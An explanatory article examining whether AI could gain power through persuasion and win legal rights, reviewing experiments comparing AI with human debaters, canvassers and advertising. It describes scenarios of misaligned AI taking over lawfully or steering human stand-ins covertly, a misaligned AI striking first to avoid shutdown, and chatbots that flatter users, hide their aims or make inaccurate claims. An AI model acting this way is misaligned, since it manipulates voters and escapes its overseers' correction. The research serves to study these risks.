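# Could AI win elections and gain legal rights?

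## The claim and the steps it depends on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change people's minds in conversation. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect such systems to become more persuasive than any human. They conclude that an AI, or a person using one, could come to power legally, by persuading people. AI systems might then gain legal rights, perhaps even protection from discrimination.

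This argument combines claims from different writers and has four steps. First, AI systems become more persuasive than people. Second, because elections depend on persuasion, the side with the more persuasive AI wins more votes. Third, those votes lead to office, or at least to influence over the people who hold it. Fourth, those with office or influence can change the law to give AI systems rights. If each step has a 70% chance given that the earlier steps happened, the chance of all four happening is 24%. The chance of AI systems gaining rights could be higher than that, because an AI could reach the later steps by other routes.

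### From persuasion to votes

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give reasons to expect the first step. An AI can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, much as a politician with a team of speechwriters picks the best speech. It does not tire, it costs little to run, and it can adjust its approach based on its conversations with everyone else. But it has no body, so it lacks body language and first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology, especially when they distrust the company behind it.

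Some of that is out of date. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how small an advantage an AI would need, points out that AI systems already generate images, video and sound. Another commenter argues that people may keep their lead in persuasion for longer than in mathematics, because evolution selected for skill at persuasion for a very long time and did not do the same for mathematics.

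Superhuman persuasion means persuading people more effectively than the best human persuaders do. Burtell and Woodside worry about systems more persuasive than 99% of humans, which is a lower standard because the best persuaders are in the remaining 1%.

Researchers measure this as a persuasive effect, the average change in people's views or actions that a message or conversation causes. To find it, they need a control group of people randomly assigned to get no message or one on an unrelated subject. Suppose that people who talked with a chatbot end up at 58 on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with a carbon tax, and the control group ends up at 54. The persuasive effect is 4 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages or between two positions on such a scale. This doesn't mean that vote share would also change by 4 points, because someone can agree more with the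 carbon tax and still vote for the party that opposes it.

The case for the second step begins with how candidates try to persuade voters now. They pay for advertising and send volunteers door to door, which is expensive and often does little. Burtell and Woodside imagine a cheaper method. After watching a televised debate, a person chats with a virtual romantic partner, a type of chatbot many people already use. The chatbot asks what the person thought of the debate, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate, in words tailored to that person. A system that did this with millions of people at once could shift opinion faster than political institutions are ready for. Burtell and Woodside add that somebody would have to permit such systems to advertise politically.

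### Whose power it would be

Discussions of AI and elections often conflate three arrangements. An AI can persuade voters on behalf of a human candidate, make the decisions while a human holds the office, or hold the office in its own name.

An AI needs no new legal status to persuade voters for a human candidate. Fortune (2023) published a thought experiment about Clogger, an imaginary AI that works for a presidential campaign. If the Republicans used it in 2024, the Democrats would probably have to respond with a similar machine, Dogger, and the campaign with the more effective machine would win. Each campaign would need an AI that is more persuasive than its opponent's, but not necessarily more persuasive than every human. Two equally effective machines might cancel each other out.

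The advantages AI gives to rival sides could not cancel out if only one side had it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats exclusive access as the danger, because a small group with sole use of an advanced AI would have unmatched help with political strategy, propaganda and finding gaps in constitutional safeguards. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) imagines the head of an AI company gradually rising in politics through persuasion. Kastner dropped the military coup from an earlier version of the scenario, reasoning that an AI able to overcome the armed forces could probably manage something less heavy-handed. In these scenarios a person ends up with the power, and AI systems get rights only if that person wants them to.

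An AI could instead make decisions through a human stand-in, who is legally the candidate or officeholder and promises to follow the AI. The term "AI candidate" covers any campaign that tells voters an AI will make the decisions if the campaign wins, whoever's name is on the ballot. A stand-in arrangement needs an eligible person willing to take the role and enough voters who like the idea. The person must also keep the promise after the election, when the AI cannot sue them for breaking it.

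*Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*, an essay published nine months after ChatGPT's release, rates a similar plan as plausible. An AI would develop a platform to suit part of the public, hire people to register a party, and attract human candidates to run for it, as a Danish artist collective tried to arrange in 2022. The essay is more sceptical that anyone could prove an AI swung a result, because election results have too many causes. People still argue over why Donald Trump won in 2016.

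An AI could also make the decisions without anyone telling the voters. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that backs several ambitious people and puts more effort behind those who make progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a milder version without any plotting, in which leaders come to rely on AI for important decisions because they cannot do better themselves (The Washington Times, 2025).

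The security technologist Bruce Schneier reports in *How AI Will Change Democracy* that in November 2023 the city of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councilman who submitted it did not tell his colleagues where the text came from, and they approved it unchanged. Because a person requested the text and elected officials voted on it, the case falls short of an AI governing.

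Holding office in its own name would require far greater legal changes. The AI would have to be legally eligible as a candidate, and voters would have to accept it as one. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) can announce that it is running for US president, as one did in an email Muir describes in *The AI candidate running for the White House*, but that does not put it on a ballot. *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* puts non-human elected officials far in the future, and Schneier thinks AI will not replace human politicians without a major cultural shift and serious changes in the law. Both judgements depend on law and public attitudes, so the technology's rapid progress since then does not by itself invalidate them.

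### Rights before office, or office before rights

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. A legal person need not be human; a company, for example, can own a building and be sued over its condition. Legal personhood also need not include the right to vote. Lawyers distinguish private-law rights (to own property, make contracts and sue) from political rights (to vote and stand for office).

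*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that advanced AI systems should have private-law rights, as companies do. It leaves open whether AI should also have political rights, and points out that many people and organisations have private-law rights without political ones. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign corporations and non-citizen immigrants, but federal law bars non-citizens from voting in federal elections. An AI could likewise own a great deal of property and still be ineligible for the presidency.

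Proponents would argue that office comes before rights. A stand-in wins a seat and sponsors a bill granting AI rights on the AI's advice, or an AI's human ally does so out of conviction or gratitude. Atkinson (2020), in *Ai for President?*, reverses the order and treats rights as a condition for office. He argues that an AI can be a full legal person and can also meet the eligibility requirements in the US Constitution, and concludes that an AI could one day be president.

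Whether legal rights or election wins come first depends on the AI's role. To hold office in its own name, an AI would need at least some rights first, because an office consists of legal powers and duties that only a legal person can hold. For such an AI, the claim that office brings rights is close to circular, since it would need the right to stand for election, one of the most contested rights, before it could win. A stand-in or human ally is already eligible, so the version of the argument in which votes come first has to rely on human candidates.

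Private-law rights could also help an AI gain political influence without running for office. *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* describes an AI that earns a profit and donates to campaigns, probably with humans handling the registration. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with property could buy influence, but add that withholding rights would not stop a reasonably capable AI from trying to gain power by persuading humans to help it.

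The steps about votes and office may not be necessary either, because AIs might gain rights through persuasion alone. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI agents too weak to seize power will pursue their goals in other ways, including by arguing directly for legal rights. They might ask for permission to do something specific, or for the general freedom to own property, enter contracts and bring legal claims.

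Protection from discrimination is a later step than any of these private-law rights. Anti-discrimination law forbids treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait listed in the law, such as race or sex. It applies in settings such as work, housing and services. For an AI to be protected in its own right, it would have to count as "someone", and the list would have to include a trait that covers it. An AI that had the right to make contracts but lacked this protection could offer its services to an employer, but it would have no legal complaint if the employer said it preferred to hire a human.

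### Why writers treat this as a catastrophic risk

The fear is mostly about misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system gained power lawfully and with public consent, the result could be very hard to reverse. Courts and police act against those who break the law, and nobody would have broken it. The voters who would have to undo the decision would be the ones the AI had already won over, and it could keep talking to them.

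Burtell and Woodside describe a slower form of the same loss. If machines hold most of a society's persuasive power, people may come to believe whatever suits the machines or the few people who run them. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents persuasion as one of many possible ways for an AI to take over. Kokotajlo (2020) raised the danger in *Persuasion Tools*, an early and openly speculative treatment, but expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, which would leave public reasoning worse off but not wrecked.

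An opposing argument is that lawful influence may be safer than conflict. Salib and Goldstein argue that a misaligned AI without rights can expect its owners to shut it down or reprogram it, which gives it a strong reason to strike first. If it could own property and make contracts, it might gain more from trade. Even so, they suggest that the law could forbid AI systems to spend their earnings on political influence.

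## How AI compares with people at changing minds

AI already seems to be more persuasive than people in typed conversations between strangers, which is the first step of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved people's opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

Earlier results were less favourable to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues recount that a 2023 review by Huang and Wang found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and that an automated debating system Slonim and colleagues described in 2021 could not match professional debaters. More recent experiments suggested that chatbots such as GPT-4 could match or beat online crowd workers, who have no special training in persuasion.

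Kobi Hackenburg works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. With many of the same colleagues, Hackenburg also led two other large studies, one on what makes an AI persuasive and one on whether AI can get people to act.

### Contests against skilled humans

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data, so they could not quietly pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

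The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A website then matched them at random with a human or an AI, without telling them which. The pair chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant rated the same position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were told to argue from facts and evidence.

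The least skilled human persuaders were 132 people from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. They earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth. To find ordinary people with a talent for persuasion, the researchers had already held a four-round elimination tournament for 1,154 Prolific workers. They invited back roughly the top tenth, 87 of whom competed against the AI. These 87 earned £24 an hour, plus a bonus that averaged about £8 a conversation and rose with their performance relative to the AI. The top four also won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

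The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted for the ten policy positions they thought they could argue best, and every human persuader argued those positions. The debaters had three weeks' notice and earned £30 an hour, with the same prizes and a similar bonus.

Forty-three debaters returned for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also read what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations. For the third experiment, the researchers hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

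The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over the group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the positions a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
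| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's two leads over the debaters are not directly comparable, because the 4.6 pp figure compares the uncoached debaters with AI's average across three experiments. Within those debaters' own experiment, AI led by 6.0 pp, and coaching closed about a third of that gap. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 pp, which is small enough to be due to chance.

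Some people may be far more persuasive than average, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. Because each person held fairly few conversations, the statistical method pulled these estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

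AI's lead was largest among people who initially opposed a position. After talking with AI, 48% of them ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. AI also led on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

In this setting, AI meets Burtell and Woodside's standard of being more persuasive than 99% of humans. It is less certain that AI is more persuasive than the very best humans, because the researchers did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. The participants were also paid volunteers talking with strangers, and AI's lead might not extend to a friend or family doctor the person already trusts. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the website blocked copying and pasting, which may have slowed people who would normally paste in a prepared answer.

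Voters might also respond differently if they knew they were talking with an AI, but the evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work by Gallegos and colleagues (2026) in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a different defence, a general warning that people read before they talk with a chatbot that tries to change their views.

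### Volume and rhetorical skill

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write.

To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues included an AI in the second experiment that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Language models follow length limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to make up for earlier misses. If a model was meant to average 51 words but had averaged 60 by the halfway point, they would then tell it to aim for 42.

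Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of −1.7 to 1.6. So AI's advantage over the best human group depended on writing more and writing faster. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

Even with the restriction, AI showed rhetorical skill: it matched elite debaters who had researched the positions and practised against it, and it was about twice as persuasive as the random laypeople. But the tie is evidence against the idea that today's AI wins because it argues better, line for line, than the best humans. It may even argue slightly worse, since it wrote more in total to achieve the same result. The restricted AI's conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7, so AI wrote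 an estimated 350 words to their 280, based on the averages.

The researchers think the extra words helped because they carried more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for that number, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. Participants' ratings are consistent with this explanation. Restricting the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people learned by about 12 points each, out of 100. Scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and people found the restricted AI more human.

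This evidence is weaker than the evidence on volume as a whole, because nobody randomly varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. It also fits poorly with a comparison between the coached debaters and the restricted AI. Coaching raised the debaters' claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing better claims.

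It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive, because the data fit three explanations. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they used warmer approaches than when they built conversations around facts. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, on the other person's values, or on open questions and listening. AI's lead over humans in those conversations was 6.0 percentage points.

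### What makes an AI more persuasive

Earlier research had already found that information was important. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 language models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They used the same kind of 0 to 100 scale, but they wanted to compare AI systems with each other and find out which changes make the systems more persuasive.

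Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in size, measured by the computation used in initial training, added about 1.6 percentage points, from a starting point of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Among models that companies had refined with their own methods, the relationship between size and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from zero.

That refinement, which developers call post-training, can matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although they were about the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

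The researchers also tried post-training of their own, based on Burtell and Woodside's idea of drafting many replies and sending the best. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change minds. At each turn the first model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the second picked one. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of freely available models, and made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the companies' leading models the gain was only 0.6 pp.

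A group without access to the best AI can therefore make up some of the difference cheaply. This makes it less likely that one company or campaign will have a persuasive AI when nobody else does. It also means that safeguards on the leading commercial models would not stop someone who started from a freely available model.

The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. Telling it to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experiences and listens without judging.

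Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. The models used the person's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine further details such as age and party. This is evidence against the idea that microtargeting makes AI persuasive, but it is a limited test of Burtell and Woodside's chatbot companion, which would know a person far better.

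The most effective combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 pp, or 26.1 pp among people who disagreed at the start. In the later contests with debaters, the AI persuaders, several of which were newer models, had an effect of about 14 pp. The two numbers are hard to compare because the issues and control groups differed, but they show no sign of a sudden jump in persuasiveness as models improved.

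### The loss of accuracy

Persuasiveness came at a cost in accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate 466,769 claims from the conversations, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. The share was lower where the models were most persuasive:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 62% accurate claims when its instructions were to use facts and evidence, and 78% otherwise.
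- For GPT-4.5 the same instruction lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The newer, more persuasive GPT-4o made accurate claims less often than the older one, by 12.5 pp.
- In the most effective combination of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

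Audiences are unlikely to correct the problem. In the later contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of a campaign's AI depends mostly on whoever builds and runs it.

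### From opinions to actions

Agreeing with a statement in a survey takes little effort, so a persuader who can get people to agree may not be able to get them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, using real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

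Two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked with an AI instructed to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral subject. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Anyone who wanted to sign then had to open a separate web page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

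The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. It also raised the share of a bonus payment that people gave to the organisation by 4.9 points. These effects are large for such short conversations. They are similar to or larger than those in many earlier experiments with canvassers or direct messages, though those experiments varied widely.

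The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures. In the second, they compared eight strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. With so few data points, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

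The results on information are clearer. Where people felt they had learned more, their opinions changed more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations for signatures were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points.

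Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points. Letting the AI mix all the strategies freely worked best, raising signing by 23.7 points. The narrow range suggests that the choice of strategy matters less than getting the person into a conversation.

One explanation, from a further analysis, is that opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Campaigns similarly choose between winning over undecided voters and getting their own supporters to the polls. An AI that is good at changing minds may not be the best one for getting supporters to vote.

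The petition experiments did not include human persuaders, so the best direct comparison of how AI and people influence actions is the fourth experiment in the study with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking with an AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6p per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3p, which was 14.7p more.

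The AI in this experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, also argued with facts, but about what a donation achieves. The researchers chose this approach because it had previously worked for getting people to act. The AI's lead came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger gifts. Participants also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. However, canvassers usually work face to face, so they couldn't use some of their skills when typing, and £1 is a small sum to give up. None of these experiments measured votes, which raise further problems.

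### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 they again surveyed participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after the original conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered about the policy positions, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead was down to 1.5 points.

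The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and some participants did not return, but the result held when they adjusted for dropouts. The result also partly answers the objection that participants had only said what the researchers wanted to hear, since that effect would be unlikely to last for months. The effect on donations did not last. When the charity participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, any extra giving by those who had talked with the AI was small enough to be due to chance.

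The change in people's views persisted more in a smaller study with a shorter follow-up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 47 people talked with a chatbot that encouraged more lenient moral judgements. Their average rating of how immoral certain acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.1 straight after the conversation and was 7.0 at a follow-up within two weeks.

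### Voice, avatars and repeated conversations

All the comparisons with human persuaders so far were in text, where a reader can take in a long message quickly. AI's advantage could be smaller in speech. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to several in a row without interrupting.

AI can change people's opinions in spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers never told GPT-4o to persuade anyone, but when they instructed it to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, opinions moved about 1.0 point in that direction compared with the control group. With the opposite instructions, opinions moved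 about 0.4 points the other way.

GPT-4o also moved opinions by about 0.4 points towards "not far enough" when it had no assigned position, so a chatbot can apparently shift opinion towards its own leanings without anyone running a campaign. It also argued better for the side it leaned towards, using evidence in 98% of those conversations. When it argued for the other side, it used evidence in 88% and changed the subject more than twice as often. It flattered people in nearly all the conversations, which made them feel more persuaded, but Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and how far opinions moved.

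That experiment had no text version for comparison. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared text with talking characters, though on shopping rather than politics. It assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation, or one of four talking animated characters: a beluga whale, Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an ordinary woman. Afterwards, people who had talked with any of the four characters were more likely to pick sustainable products in a simulated shop than people in the other two groups. The chatbot and the ordinary woman used the same facts and similar instructions, so the way the AI was presented must have made the difference. The experiment could not separate the effects of the face, the voice and the act of speaking.

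About two months later, after another session with the same character, people who had talked with the whale still chose more sustainable products than those who had talked with nobody. Only 287 of the original participants returned, and the whale was not clearly more persuasive than the other characters. Participants made no real purchases, and the experiment included no human persuader.

Repeated conversations better reflect how people use chatbots, and they might sustain a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that over successive sessions, people felt closer to a chatbot and volunteered more information about themselves. Both changes could make later persuasion easier, but the study cannot show that either made people more open to persuasion, or that one change caused the other.

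*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI in spring 2025. They discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and reported after each conversation how far it had changed their opinion. Researchers can use the data to see whether the reported change grows or shrinks from week to week. But every participant talked with an AI, so no control group shows how much opinions would have changed without the conversations.

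## What it takes to turn persuasion into votes

A campaign whose AI can change minds in conversation still has to get voters to talk to it and keep them interested. The effect has to last until they vote, supporters have to turn out, and rivals will respond, perhaps with an AI of their own. There is less evidence on these steps than on persuasion itself, and it suggests that most of the effect is lost before it turns into votes.

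### Experiments around real elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change how people planned to vote in three national elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025).

In the US experiment, held in late summer 2024, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then spent about six minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with an AI and rated the candidates again. The researchers randomly decided which candidate the AI supported and whether it discussed policy or personality. They told it to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its case to the person. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to the publisher's summary from Nature Asia (2025).

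People who talked with the pro-Trump AI ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris AI. This gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so each accounts for only part of it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

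The effect on intended votes was similar in size. The share of people who would have voted for Harris that day rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump AI. So nearly everyone kept the voting plans they started with. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who also studies AI persuasion, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot can make people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own.

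Accounts of the study differ on which voters moved furthest. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, while Science News reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump. The researchers' own analysis fits the first account, because the gap between the two AIs' effects was wider among people who leaned towards Trump.

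The researchers repeated the experiment before the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025 and found much larger effects. The table shows the gaps between people who talked with rival AIs. The Canadian and Polish figures are for an AI with the standard instructions.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0 to 100 scale) | Gap in intended votes (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
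| Canadian federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Polish presidential, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The experiments cannot show why Canadians and Poles moved more. Americans may have had firmer opinions because they already knew both candidates very well. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts, about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, is consistent with that explanation, since many voters had probably thought less about the measure. Among the 193 people without an extreme view, those who talked with an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose AI argued against it.

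Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in preference shrank by more than half in Canada and by about three quarters in Poland. But some of the AIs' claims were inaccurate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that the AIs made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates, across countries and models.

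The researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later. On average, participants had kept 34% of the change in candidate preference measured right after the conversation. About 16% of participants did not return, and if all of them had gone back to their original views, the figure would be 25%.

This method follows people whose preferences shifted, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. When the researchers directly compared the two randomly assigned groups, the remaining gap in preference was too small to distinguish from zero, though their simulations suggest that this kind of comparison would often miss an effect that had partly faded. For intended votes, the comparison showed a clear lasting effect for Harris (3.0 percentage points) and none for Trump (0.0 points). The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can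 shift voting intentions for a day than for a month.

### What campaigns normally achieve

A shift of two or three points is large for a political campaign. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments in which real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Kalla and Broockman also ran nine experiments of their own on personal contact, and the average effect was again zero.

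Timing explains part of this. As Mother Jones describes the results, advertising a few months before an election appears to persuade people, but the effect wears off by election day. Party loyalty is another reason. By a general election, most voters can learn what they want to know from the candidates' party labels.

Persuasion can work on some voters even when its average effect is zero. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017), a summary for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman, describes how Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find which voters it could persuade. Those voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, choosing whom to talk to based on these experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition. An AI that held thousands of early conversations might find persuadable groups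 faster, which could be more useful to a campaign than eloquence.

The field experiments and the *Nature* study are hard to compare. Canvassers talk to people who are busy, have heard from the other side and can close the door. Participants in the *Nature* study had agreed to take part, and they mostly answered minutes after hearing from only one side. Even the comparison with advertisements is indirect, because it uses advertising effects from earlier experiments with different participants.

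Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned Americans to talk with one of four AI models about immigration, watch a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the same side, or watch something unrelated. Talking with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, while the video raised it by 13.5 points.

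On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 pp, compared with 5.9 pp for the video advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video page blank, and the researchers had to adapt the video's figure from an earlier study. That study used older models and found that AI did no better than advertisements. The newer models' larger effect may partly reflect the time people spent with them, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words. Chen and colleagues measured opinions among people who had to watch or talk, so the results do not show how many voters would choose to do either.

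### Getting voters into a conversation

Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance, but the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total impact also depends on how many people see it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both parts in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. A chatbot works only if people reply, whereas an advertisement appears whether or not they want it. So the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, first without payment and then for $1. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

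The table gives their estimates. The effect is the change they expected to remain about a month later, and they counted each person won over as a vote.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (pp) | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat after an unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat after an invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
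| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but the researchers treated similar survey results very differently. In the survey experiments, the chatbot and the human video each had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points. The researchers assumed that all of this effect would survive in real life for the chatbot, but only 1% of it for advertisements, the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted.

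The median expert thought that advertisements would keep 14% of their effect. At that rate, they would cost about $7 per vote, far less than any of the chatbot methods. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per vote. The chatbot may lose less of its effect than advertisements do, because people who type replies are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those from Prolific, so assuming no loss is too generous.

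The cost estimates are for votes, but the 5 pp figure is a change in support for an immigration policy, so the real cost of a vote is probably higher for both methods.

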